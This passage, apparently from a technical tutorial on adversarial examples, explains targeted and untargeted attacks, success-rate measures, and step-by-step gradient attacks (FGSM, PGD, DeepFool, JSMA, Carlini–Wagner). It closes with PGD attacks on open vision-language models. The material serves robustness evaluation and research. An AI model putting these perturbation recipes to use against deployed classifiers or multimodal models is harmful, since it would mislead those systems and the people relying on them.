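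Under the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest change that leaves class 1 is 0.2, again at (0.8, 0.8), and the smallest that reaches class 3 is 0.867, at about (0.133, −0.267). A budget of 0.3 therefore permits the untargeted attack but not the targeted attack toward class 3. All these points are ties between classes, and the slightest further step breaks the tie. The sign steps lead to the same two ℓ∞ points, because raising the loss for class 1 lowers the first input and raises the second, while lowering the loss for class 3 lowers both.

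A targeted attack with class 2 as the target would need a perturbation exactly as large as the untargeted attack does. In general, the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest targeted perturbation across all possible target classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for every target class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

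### Choosing the target

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier may cause only a minor error, because some ImageNet classes are very similar. Kurakin and colleagues complained that such attacks can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They considered untargeted attacks sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few classes, all clearly distinct. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, which are easy and relatively harmless to confuse.

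In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) collected 289,244 cases in which an image made to fool one network also fooled another. In 71% of them (75% by the paper's raw count), the wrong label was among the five most likely classes for the clean image. Of the adversarial examples made from photographs of dogs and other canines, 85% were classified as a different canine, although canines make up only 13% of the classes. One of the two attacks allowed changes of up to 38/255, far above the usual limit, and images that have to fool a second network may well behave differently from images made to fool a network directly. But *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) found the same tendency in direct attacks with DeepFool, an untargeted method that searches for the nearest boundary. The new labels were mostly close to the old ones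 in both appearance and meaning.

A targeted attack avoids trivial errors if its target is far enough from the truth. Researchers choose targets in several ways:

- They pick a wrong class at random, which measures the average case.
- They pick the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability on the clean image. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this choice to get errors such as a dog mistaken for an aeroplane.
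- They attack every wrong class, or a sample of them, and report the easiest and the hardest.
- They pick the class whose name is most or least similar in meaning to the true one. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, proposed using language models for this. They object to the least likely class because it can depend on accidents of the particular image, such as its background.

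The choice makes a large difference to the size of the perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports these average ℓ2 lengths for its own attack, which always reached its target:

| Data set | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The CIFAR-10 figure for the easiest target is too low, because the classifier already mislabelled about a fifth of the images and those needed no change. For ImageNet, the paper labels the outer columns "untargeted" and "least likely", although its text describes the easiest and hardest of 100 randomly chosen targets. Under either description the gap between these columns is wide, and it is wider still in ℓ0, where the attack changed 48 pixels for the easiest target, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the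 hardest.

Choosing a good target can help even an attacker who would accept any error. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) studied attacks that use only the classifier's output scores and search by trial and error. They found that attacks that only try to lower the true class's probability drift, because the lost probability spreads over many classes instead of concentrating in one. They therefore ran the attack untargeted for a few steps, then targeted whichever wrong class had the highest probability, while still counting any wrong label as a success.

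On ResNet-50, with 100 ImageNet photographs and at most 10,000 steps, this raised the success rate of the SimBA attack from 43% to 70% and that of Square Attack from 81% to 94%. Targeting a random wrong class instead lowered the rates to 14% and 53%. The benefit disappeared when Square Attack used the margin, which already tracks the highest-scoring wrong class at every step. It also disappeared on two adversarially trained networks, where most images were either misclassified within 100 steps or not at all.

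### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker reaches the goal. Papers differ in which images they attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compute the untargeted rate only on images that the classifier labels correctly to begin with. Robust accuracy, the share of all test images still labelled correctly under attack, then follows from it:

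robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − untargeted success rate)

Clean accuracy is the accuracy without an attack. For the Swin-L classifier mentioned earlier, the formula gives 0.797 × (1 − 0.218) = 0.623.

The formula for robust accuracy does not work with a targeted success rate, because an attack that misses its target can still cause an error. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. A targeted attack on those 80 moves 32 to the target class and 28 to other wrong classes, and leaves 20 with the right label. The targeted success rate is 40%, so the formula gives a robust accuracy of 48%, but the classifier labels only 20% of the images correctly under attack.

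In the three-class example, suppose an attacker targeting class 3 has an ℓ2 budget of 1 and moves the input straight toward the point where class 3's score equals class 1's. The input crosses into class 2 after a distance of 0.894 and stays there until the budget runs out, so the attack causes a misclassification but fails to reach class 3.

Targeted attacks often change an image's label without reaching the target. Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran five attacks on three ImageNet classifiers. When they used CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to choose the least similar targets, the attacks changed the label of 77% of the images on average but reached the target on only 39%, leaving 38% with a new label other than the target. With the most similar targets, the attacks reached the target on 55%.

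Which rate to report became a point of dispute over a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to a clean image and to an adversarial version of it. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) gave only targeted results for ImageNet, on the ground that accuracy under targeted attack is much more meaningful there. It claimed an accuracy of 27.9% with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the published model with up to 1,000 steps, where the defence's own test code used 20. They reached randomly chosen targets 98.6% of the time and brought accuracy down to 0.6%, so about 0.8% of the images had a wrong label other than the target. An untargeted attack left an accuracy of 0.1%. (The developers of the defence told them that the original figures came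 from different, unreleased models.)

Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the choice of measure. Producing a chosen label is harder than producing any error, so a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that also resists untargeted attacks. The problem with sled dogs is therefore a good reason to require targeted results for a proposed attack, but not to accept them alone for a proposed defence. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest considering how similar the classes are when counting untargeted successes, which would let a defender discount confusions between breeds without ignoring other errors.

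### What it costs to choose the label

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones in several respects. *BlackboxBench* (2023), for example, found that targeted attacks need more queries and transfer less well when the attacker has no access to the model's gradients. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues asked how much larger the perturbation has to be for a targeted attack, and whether the difference shrinks as images get larger. They measured the perturbation δ by its mean squared error, γ = ‖δ‖²/n, where n is the number of values in the image.

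Their theorem treats an image as a point in the n-dimensional cube [0, 1]ⁿ, which the classifier divides into one region per label. It makes two assumptions. Every region must fill at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, however large n is, and the probability density of each class's images must stay below some bound U. Then, for any γ, the share of a class's images that an attacker can move into any chosen region is at least

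1 − U · exp(−πnγ)

with a mean squared error that approaches γ as n grows. An existing theorem says much the same about untargeted attacks, so in the limit choosing the label costs nothing extra.

The proof relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of volume in high dimensions to lie close to any large region. If a region fills at least half the cube, the points further than ε from it take up at most exp(−πε²) of the volume. A target region will usually be smaller than half, so the attacker needs some extra distance ε₀. Imagine that less than half the cube lay within ε₀ of the target region. The rest would then fill more than half, and all but exp(−πε₀²) of the cube would lie within ε₀ of it. The target region would have to fit into that remainder, which is impossible if ε₀ is large enough to make the remainder smaller than V₀. The distance that suffices is

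ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

So at least half the cube lies within ε₀ of the target region, and nearly all of it lies within ε₀ + ε. The extra distance ε₀ multiplies the squared error by (1 + ε₀/ε)². This factor tends to 1 as the image gets larger, because ε = √(nγ) grows while ε₀ stays fixed.

It does so slowly. Take an ordinary ImageNet input, with n = 150,528, and let the smallest region fill a tenth of the cube. Then ε₀ is 0.86. At a mean squared error of 10⁻⁵, ε is 1.23 and the factor is still about 2.9. At 10⁻⁴ it is 1.5. (The formula at the end of the published proof has an unnecessary extra 2 in front of ε₀/ε, which would make the factors 5.7 and 2.1.)

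The assumptions are a bigger problem. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend V₀ by pointing out that with m classes the average region fills 1/m of the cube, but this does not limit how small the smallest region can be. Nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like noise, and a classifier's accuracy on photographs is little guide to how it divides those images among the classes.

The bound on density fails on the paper's own images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enlarged each class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, cropping and otherwise varying the originals, then computed the volume of a box that just contained them. The volume was exp(−λn), with λ between 0.66 and 2.97 depending on the class and the resolution. If all of a class's images lie inside such a box, their density must reach at least exp(λn) somewhere, so U grows exponentially with the size of the image.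 The theorem then guarantees nothing unless πγ exceeds λ. Even for the smallest λ, this requires a mean squared error above 0.21, which means changing a typical value by almost half its full range. The measured perturbations were thousands of times smaller. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude this about the untargeted theorem, but it also applies to their own theorem, which uses the same bound.

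The evidence that targeting adds little to the perturbation an attack needs therefore has to come from their experiments. They used three image sets: photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and pictures from 10 image generators, where the classifier had to identify the generator (ResynthDB). They scaled each set to four resolutions and trained 16 classifiers per resolution, some with defences. They then attacked the most robust of the 16 with a gradient attack that stopped as soon as it succeeded, and recorded the mean squared error needed to succeed on 90% of the images. For targeted attacks, they left out images that belonged to the target class or that the classifier already assigned to it.

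Targeted attacks needed this many times the squared error of untargeted ones:

| Images | Target | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
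| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

Because these are ratios of squared errors, the corresponding ratios of ℓ2 length are smaller, at 1.5 to 2 for the average target and 1.7 to 2.5 for the hardest. Both kinds of attack needed smaller perturbations at higher resolutions, so the absolute gap between them shrank in every case.

The evidence that the ratio shrinks is weaker. Food-30 provides the cleanest comparison, because the same type of classifier, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at all four resolutions. Its average ratio fell steadily from 3.56 to 2.63. On ResynthDB, the ratio rose again to 3.90 at the highest resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations, but the most robust classifier also changed at that resolution, from an adversarially trained EfficientNet to one built on CLIP. The absolute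 size of the ratios is also uncertain, because the untargeted attacks used a step size tuned to keep the perturbation small, while the targeted attacks used a fixed one. This may have made targeted attacks appear to need larger perturbations than they do.

None of these tasks has more than 30 classes. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack has far more wrong labels to choose from, and the easiest one to reach is likely to need a much smaller perturbation than a typical one. On ImageNet, the perturbations in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* were three times as long for a random target as for an untargeted attack, or roughly nine times as large in squared error.

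## Gradient-based attacks step by step

Most white-box attacks build on the signed steps described in the previous section. Some fix the budget ε and look for the perturbation within it that changes the loss the most. Others look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label.

### A single signed step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and takes one step. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, partly because L-BFGS, the optimiser used to make the pictures misclassified as ostriches, was too slow to generate many adversarial examples during training.

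The method follows from treating the loss as linear near the clean image. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For a small perturbation δ,

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

An ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum on its own. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. This gives

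δ = ε · sign(g)

and a predicted rise in the loss of ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. A pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient, because under ℓ∞ the extra change costs nothing. Under an ℓ2 budget the pixels compete for a shared length, and the best perturbation is εg/‖g‖₂, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a linear score. A linear score for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 weights, one for each value in the image. If each weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε = 8/255, changing one value by the full budget moves the score by 0.000314. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.000314 = 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.000314 = 0.017. Both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. If the score is the difference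 between two logits, the aligned perturbation multiplies the odds between the two classes by about 2.6, while the random one typically changes them by less than 2%.

The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the clean photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one signed step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, that step corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. The attack was untargeted, so "gibbon" was not chosen in advance.

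Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates over whole test sets. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A network with maxout units (a type of nonlinear unit) got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. That budget is about 64 grey levels, far more than the panda example needed. They justify it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits. For a linear classifier with two classes, the signed step is exact, because no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. It raised the error rate of one such classifier, which told 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

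In the three-class example, the input is (1, 0.6) and the classifier correctly predicts class 1. An untargeted step of 0.3 lowers the first value and raises the second, giving (0.7, 0.9). The logits are then 0.7, 0.9 and −1.6, so the classifier predicts class 2 and the attack succeeds. A step of 0.3 towards class 3 lowers both values, giving (0.7, 0.3) and logits of 0.7, 0.3 and −1.0. The target's logit has risen by 0.6 but is still the lowest, and the classifier still predicts class 1. More steps within the same 0.3 limit would not help, because the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches class 3 is 0.867.

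On real networks, a bigger step often doesn't help either. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an ImageNet test in which the error rate stayed between 63% and 69% as ε grew from 2 to 32 levels. In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard found that on some data sets even a very large ε left some images correctly classified. This happens because the gradient describes how the loss changes near the clean image, and a long step goes beyond that region.

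One-step attacks are least effective when they are targeted. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tried one-step attacks on an ImageNet classifier, searching for the best ε for each image. The attacks succeeded on 2% of the images when the target class was chosen at random, and on none when it was the hardest class to reach. They always succeeded when it was the easiest class, with an average ε of 0.004, or about one level on the 0–255 pixel scale.

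### Many small steps

The obvious repair is to recompute the gradient along the way. Kurakin and colleagues did this by repeating the signed step with a small step size α and clipping the result to the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and started it from random points. For an untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ budget, it works like this:

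1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every value of the clean image, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of loss(x', y) at the current image x'.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient to x'.
4. Project x' back into the budget. Any value that is more than ε away from the clean image's value moves to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip all values to the range from 0 to 1.
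6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. Restart from new random points, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs changes the label.

A targeted attack uses loss(x', t) in step 2, subtracts the update in step 3 instead of adding it, and succeeds only if the classifier returns t. With an ℓ2 budget, the update in step 3 is αg/‖g‖₂, and step 4 scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer.

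A small example shows why the extra steps and the random start matter. Suppose an attacker may change two pixels by amounts u and v, each between −0.3 and 0.3, and the loss rises by u + v − 6uv. The first two terms are the linear approximation at the clean image. The last term is the curvature, which lowers the loss when u and v have the same sign. The gradient is (1 − 6v, 1 − 6u).

| Attack | Where it ends | Rise in loss |
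|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.3 from the clean image | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.06 |
| Steps of 0.05 from the clean image | alternates between (0.15, 0.15) and (0.20, 0.20) | about 0.16 |
| Steps of 0.1 from (0.05, 0) | alternates between (0.15, 0.10) and (0.25, 0.20) | about 0.16 |
| Steps of 0.05 from (0.05, 0) | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.54 |

The linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.6 for the single step, ten times the actual rise. Small steps from the clean image do better but stall on the diagonal, where both pixels always receive the same update. If the attack starts slightly off the diagonal, the first pixel passes 1/6 before the second does, and the gradient for the second pixel turns negative. After twelve steps the attack reaches (0.3, −0.3), one of the two best points available. From the same start, the attack fails if the steps are too large.

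A real loss depends on thousands of pixels, so nobody can check every corner. Mądry and colleagues instead ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find points with a much higher loss than those PGD finds. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist, and that their experiments show only that such points are hard to find using gradients.

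Their accuracy figures show what the additional computation gains. An ordinary MNIST network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a single signed step of 0.3, so it left little for a stronger attack to do. An adversarially trained network, which had learned from adversarial examples made against it during training, was a harder test:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Gradients per image | MNIST accuracy (ε = 0.3) |
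|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 98.8% |
| one signed step | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, a one-step attack reduced a similarly trained network's accuracy to 56.1%, a 7-step attack to 50.0%, and a 20-step attack to 45.8%. The restarts on MNIST found new failures even though their final losses were very similar. An image counts as misclassified if any of the 20 runs succeeds, and a small difference in loss can determine whether a run succeeds on an image near the boundary.

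The step size has to suit the number of steps. In the CIFAR-10 tests, each step was 2 levels, so 7 steps could move a pixel value by at most 14 levels. The permitted range is 16 levels wide, and a value may need to cross all of it after an unlucky random start. Twenty steps can move a value by up to 40 levels, more than twice the width of the range.

Mądry and colleagues also give an example of a misleading one-step test. Uri Shaham and colleagues had earlier claimed 70% accuracy for their defence at ε = 0.7, based on FGSM alone. But an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn the whole image a uniform grey, leaving no digit for a classifier to recognise.

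### Momentum and automatic step sizes

Two refinements deal with the kind of stalling in the third row of the two-pixel table. With momentum, the attack keeps a running total m of past gradients and steps according to the sign of the total:

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁

x' ← x' + α · sign(m)

The constant μ sets how much weight earlier gradients get, and dividing by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, scales each gradient to the same total size. The survey *Adversarial Examples* describes this as momentum applied to FGSM, and *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) says it is meant to speed up the updates. Since the step uses only the sign of m, momentum mainly prevents one contrary gradient from reversing a pixel's direction if the earlier ones agreed strongly enough. In the two-pixel example with steps of 0.1 and μ = 0.9, the attack again arrives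 at (0.25, 0.20), where both gradients are negative. The first pixel's accumulated total is still positive, so that pixel keeps rising, while the second pixel turns back. The attack then reaches (0.3, −0.3) after seven steps in total.

An automatic rule would shorten the step when progress stops. In the example, the loss falls slightly when the attack moves from (0.15, 0.10) to (0.25, 0.20). If the attack returns to the better point and halves its step to 0.05, it escapes and reaches the same corner. AutoAttack's version of PGD uses this principle. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), which breaks attacks down into interchangeable parts, describes an optimiser that combines momentum with a step size that depends on the image's progress towards the attacker's goal. Adjusting the step automatically saves the attacker from tuning α separately for each model, and a badly tuned α can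 make a model look more robust than it is.

Adam, an optimiser widely used for training networks, adapts the step size for each pixel separately. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam in their attack. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam found them much faster. Neither momentum nor a well-chosen step size helps when the gradient is exactly zero.

### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

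PGD searches for a successful perturbation within a single budget, ε. An attack that finds the smallest successful perturbation for each image gives the robust accuracy at every budget at once, because robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. In practice the attack may miss a smaller perturbation, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

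Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from the case in which the answer is exact. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest way to the boundary is straight along w:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

A neural network's decision boundary is usually curved, so DeepFool works with a linear approximation of the network at the current image. It moves the image to the boundary of that approximation, then repeats the process from there until the label changes.

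With more than two classes, it does this for each rival class. Let fₖ be the score of class k and f₀ the score of the original class. The distance to the linearised boundary with class k is

|fₖ − f₀| / ‖∇fₖ − ∇f₀‖₂

DeepFool computes this distance for every k, picks the smallest, and moves the input to the corresponding boundary. In the three-class example, the distances are 0.4/√2 = 0.283 for class 2 and 2.6/√5 = 1.163 for class 3, so it moves the input to (0.8, 0.8), where classes 1 and 2 tie. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the input over the boundary. The ℓ∞ version replaces the ℓ2 length in the denominator with the sum of absolute values, which gives distances of 0.4/2 = 0.2 for class 2 and 2.6/3 = 0.867 for class 3.

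DeepFool is untargeted. Restricting it to a single rival class would not make it targeted, because the point it reached might lie inside a third class, as it does here for class 3.

In tests on a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for a single signed step. DeepFool took about a second per image, L-BFGS more than 50 seconds and the signed step 0.18 seconds. On GoogLeNet, the signed step's perturbation was 25 times as long as DeepFool's. The comparison with the signed step favors DeepFool, because a signed step changes every pixel equally, which is the best shape under ℓ∞ but makes the perturbation longer than necessary under ℓ2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so the signed step changed most images more than it needed to. The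 comparison with L-BFGS is more informative because both methods look for a short ℓ2 perturbation for each image.

DeepFool is a greedy attack that moves towards the decision boundary that appears nearest at each step and stops as soon as the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents FAB, a related attack that pulls each step back towards the clean image and keeps searching after its first success. FAB also restarts from random points half as far from the clean image as the best adversarial example found so far. In a test on an adversarially trained MNIST network, FAB did worse when its designers removed the pull towards the clean image, a change that made it similar to an improved DeepFool.

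### Changing only a few pixels

A signed step changes almost every pixel, so it is unsuitable for an ℓ0 budget. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues designed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) for that case in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). JSMA first computes the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel. These derivatives form the Jacobian, which the paper calls the forward derivative. The attack then uses the Jacobian to build a saliency map, which ranks the pixels by how much changing them would push the classifier toward the target class.

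The usual version ranks pairs of pixels. For each pair, it computes α (not the step size here), the combined effect of raising both pixels on the target class's output, and β, their combined effect on the outputs of all other classes. Among pairs that raise the target's output (α > 0) and lower the total of the others (β < 0), the attack picks the one with the largest product α|β|. It sets both pixels to an extreme value, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the classifier returns the target class or the number of changed pixels passes a limit.

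The sum in β can make the attack reject useful changes. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The least likely class is usually too far behind for the increase to matter, so the change would be very good, but the attack rejects it because β is positive. The search over pairs also becomes very slow for large images. An ImageNet input of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values and therefore tens of billions of pairs to compare at every step. Carlini and Wagner list JSMA as failing on all ImageNet images because the search takes too long, so the result doesn't show that suitable pixels are missing.

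Their own ℓ0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with every pixel free to change and finds a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm. It then permanently restores the pixel whose change contributed least to reaching the target, and searches again with the rest. When the search fails, the attack returns the last successful set of pixels. With random targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56.

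### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The ℓ2 attack inside that procedure is the one usually meant by "the Carlini–Wagner attack". It adapts the penalised problem of Szegedy and colleagues:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here n is the number of pixel values, and c multiplies the penalty f rather than the size, so a large c now favours reaching the target. Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalties, including the cross-entropy that Szegedy and colleagues had used, and settled on the targeted margin described earlier, computed from the logits and with a floor:

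f(x') = max( max{z(k) : k ≠ t} − z(t), −κ )

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must be above the highest other logit for the penalty to reach zero. Once it does, only the size of the perturbation matters, so with κ = 0 the resulting image lies just at the decision boundary. A margin of 5 makes the target class e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the next most likely class. A larger margin requires a larger perturbation, but the resulting images are also more likely to fool other networks.

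The penalty uses logits because softmax is nearly flat when the classifier is very sure of the clean image. The target's probability hardly changes at first, much like the vanishing factor g(1 − g) that stopped the early attacks on PDF detectors, so a penalty based on probabilities needs an enormous c to have any effect. Once the image has moved a little, the probability begins to change quickly, and the same c makes the penalty overwhelm the size term. For one of the probability-based functions, the suitable c averaged about a million. Logits change almost linearly between the clean image and the adversarial one, so a single c suits the whole path.

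In the comparison on MNIST with random targets, the logit margin succeeded every time. Three functions based on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with perturbations a quarter longer. (The paper's text calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which its own table does not bear out.)

The condition that every pixel stay between 0 and 1 is awkward for optimisers with momentum, because clipping moves the image to a place the optimiser did not choose. Carlini and Wagner avoid it by changing variables. They write each value of the altered image as

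xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and search over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid image and the optimiser can move freely. (A fully black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so the implementation stretches the range very slightly.) The gain over ordinary projection was nil in their tests, with average lengths of 3.47 and 3.41. Clipping inside the objective function did worse, at 4.11, because the gradient vanishes for any value that has gone past the limit.

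The constant c still has to be found for each image. If it is too small, the attack stops short of the target, and if it is too large, the optimiser takes a longer route than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search for the smallest c that succeeds. In the three-class example with class 2 as the target and κ = 0, the best perturbation for a given c is (−c/2, c/2) while class 1 is ahead. At c = 0.2 this gives (0.9, 0.7), which is still class 1. At c = 0.4 it gives (0.8, 0.8), the nearest point on the boundary. With κ = 0.2, c has to rise to 0.6 to reach the full lead, and the result is (0.7, 0.9). If the target is class 3, the smallest sufficient c is about 1.07 and the attack ends at (0, 0), the correct answer from the earlier calculation. It does not stop at the tie between classes 1 and 3, because the margin is always measured against the strongest rival, which by then is class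 2.

All this makes the attack slow. The comparison of penalty functions used 20 values of c per image and target, with 10,000 Adam steps for each value. That is up to 200,000 gradients, while FGSM needs one. Most of the steps for each value were unnecessary, since Adam usually came close to its final result within the first 1,000. The attack can also start from several random points near the clean image, in case one run gets stuck in a poor local minimum. At the end, it rounds the pixels to whole brightness levels. If rounding undoes a very small perturbation, the attack adjusts single pixels by one level until it succeeds again.

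For ℓ∞, Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10% whenever all the changes fit below it. Simply replacing the ℓ2 length with the largest change works poorly, because the gradient then acts only on the pixel that changed most, and the attack ends up alternating between two pixels.

### How the methods compare

Carlini and Wagner ran their ℓ∞ attack against the two signed-step methods, with a search for the smallest ε that worked on each image. These are the average sizes for randomly chosen targets, with the success rate in brackets:

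| Data set | One signed step | Iterated signed steps | Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| ImageNet | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 (100%) |

The biggest improvement comes from taking more than one step. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the more elaborate attack gains little over iterated signed steps, which take about a tenth of the time. On ImageNet, it needs a change of 1.5 brightness levels, while iterated signed steps need about 2.5. The paper claims that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to obtain any label on ImageNet, but the averages support this only for easy targets, which needed a change of one level (0.004), while the hardest needed about 2.5 levels (0.01).

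The choice of method matters more under ℓ2. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation had an average length of 0.32 with the easiest targets, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Part of the gap may arise because Carlini–Wagner could keep the best result from 100 targets, while DeepFool ran once.

| Method | What it looks for | Norm | Cost per image | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | worst loss within ε, targeted or not | ℓ∞ | one gradient | overshoots on a curved loss; rarely hits a chosen label |
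| PGD | worst loss within ε, targeted or not | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | steps × restarts, often hundreds of gradients | badly chosen step size; too few steps or starts |
| DeepFool | smallest change to any other label | ℓ2, adaptable to others | one gradient per class in each iteration | stops at the first boundary it crosses |
| JSMA | few changed pixels, chosen label | ℓ0 | a full Jacobian and a search over pairs for each change | rejects useful pixels; too slow for large images |
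| Carlini–Wagner | smallest change to a chosen label | ℓ2, with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions | thousands of gradients for each value of c | unsuitable c; local minima |

All five attacks need informative gradients from the classifier. If the logits are very large, softmax returns values so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and an attack that works on probabilities never changes the clean image. Defensive distillation made several older attacks fail this way. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone has ruled out a fault in the attack.

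### The same attack on open vision-language models

These methods can also work on models that don't choose from a list of labels. PGD needs only a loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels, and both can be computed for a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. The gradient runs back from the words of the answer through the language model to the part that processes the image.

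Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, tested two vision-language models with publicly available weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. LLaVA passes image features to its language model through a simple projection layer, whereas Llama 3.2 Vision uses additional attention layers. They tested the models on 500 questions about photographs from the VQA v2 data set, using white-box, untargeted PGD with an ℓ∞ budget to alter the photographs but not the questions. The attack took 5 steps of half a brightness level at the smallest budget and 30 steps of 16 levels at the largest. An answer counted as correct if it matched one of the human answers or if either contained the other.

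| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

(In the last run Llama's accuracy without an attack was 41.6%, on a new random sample.)

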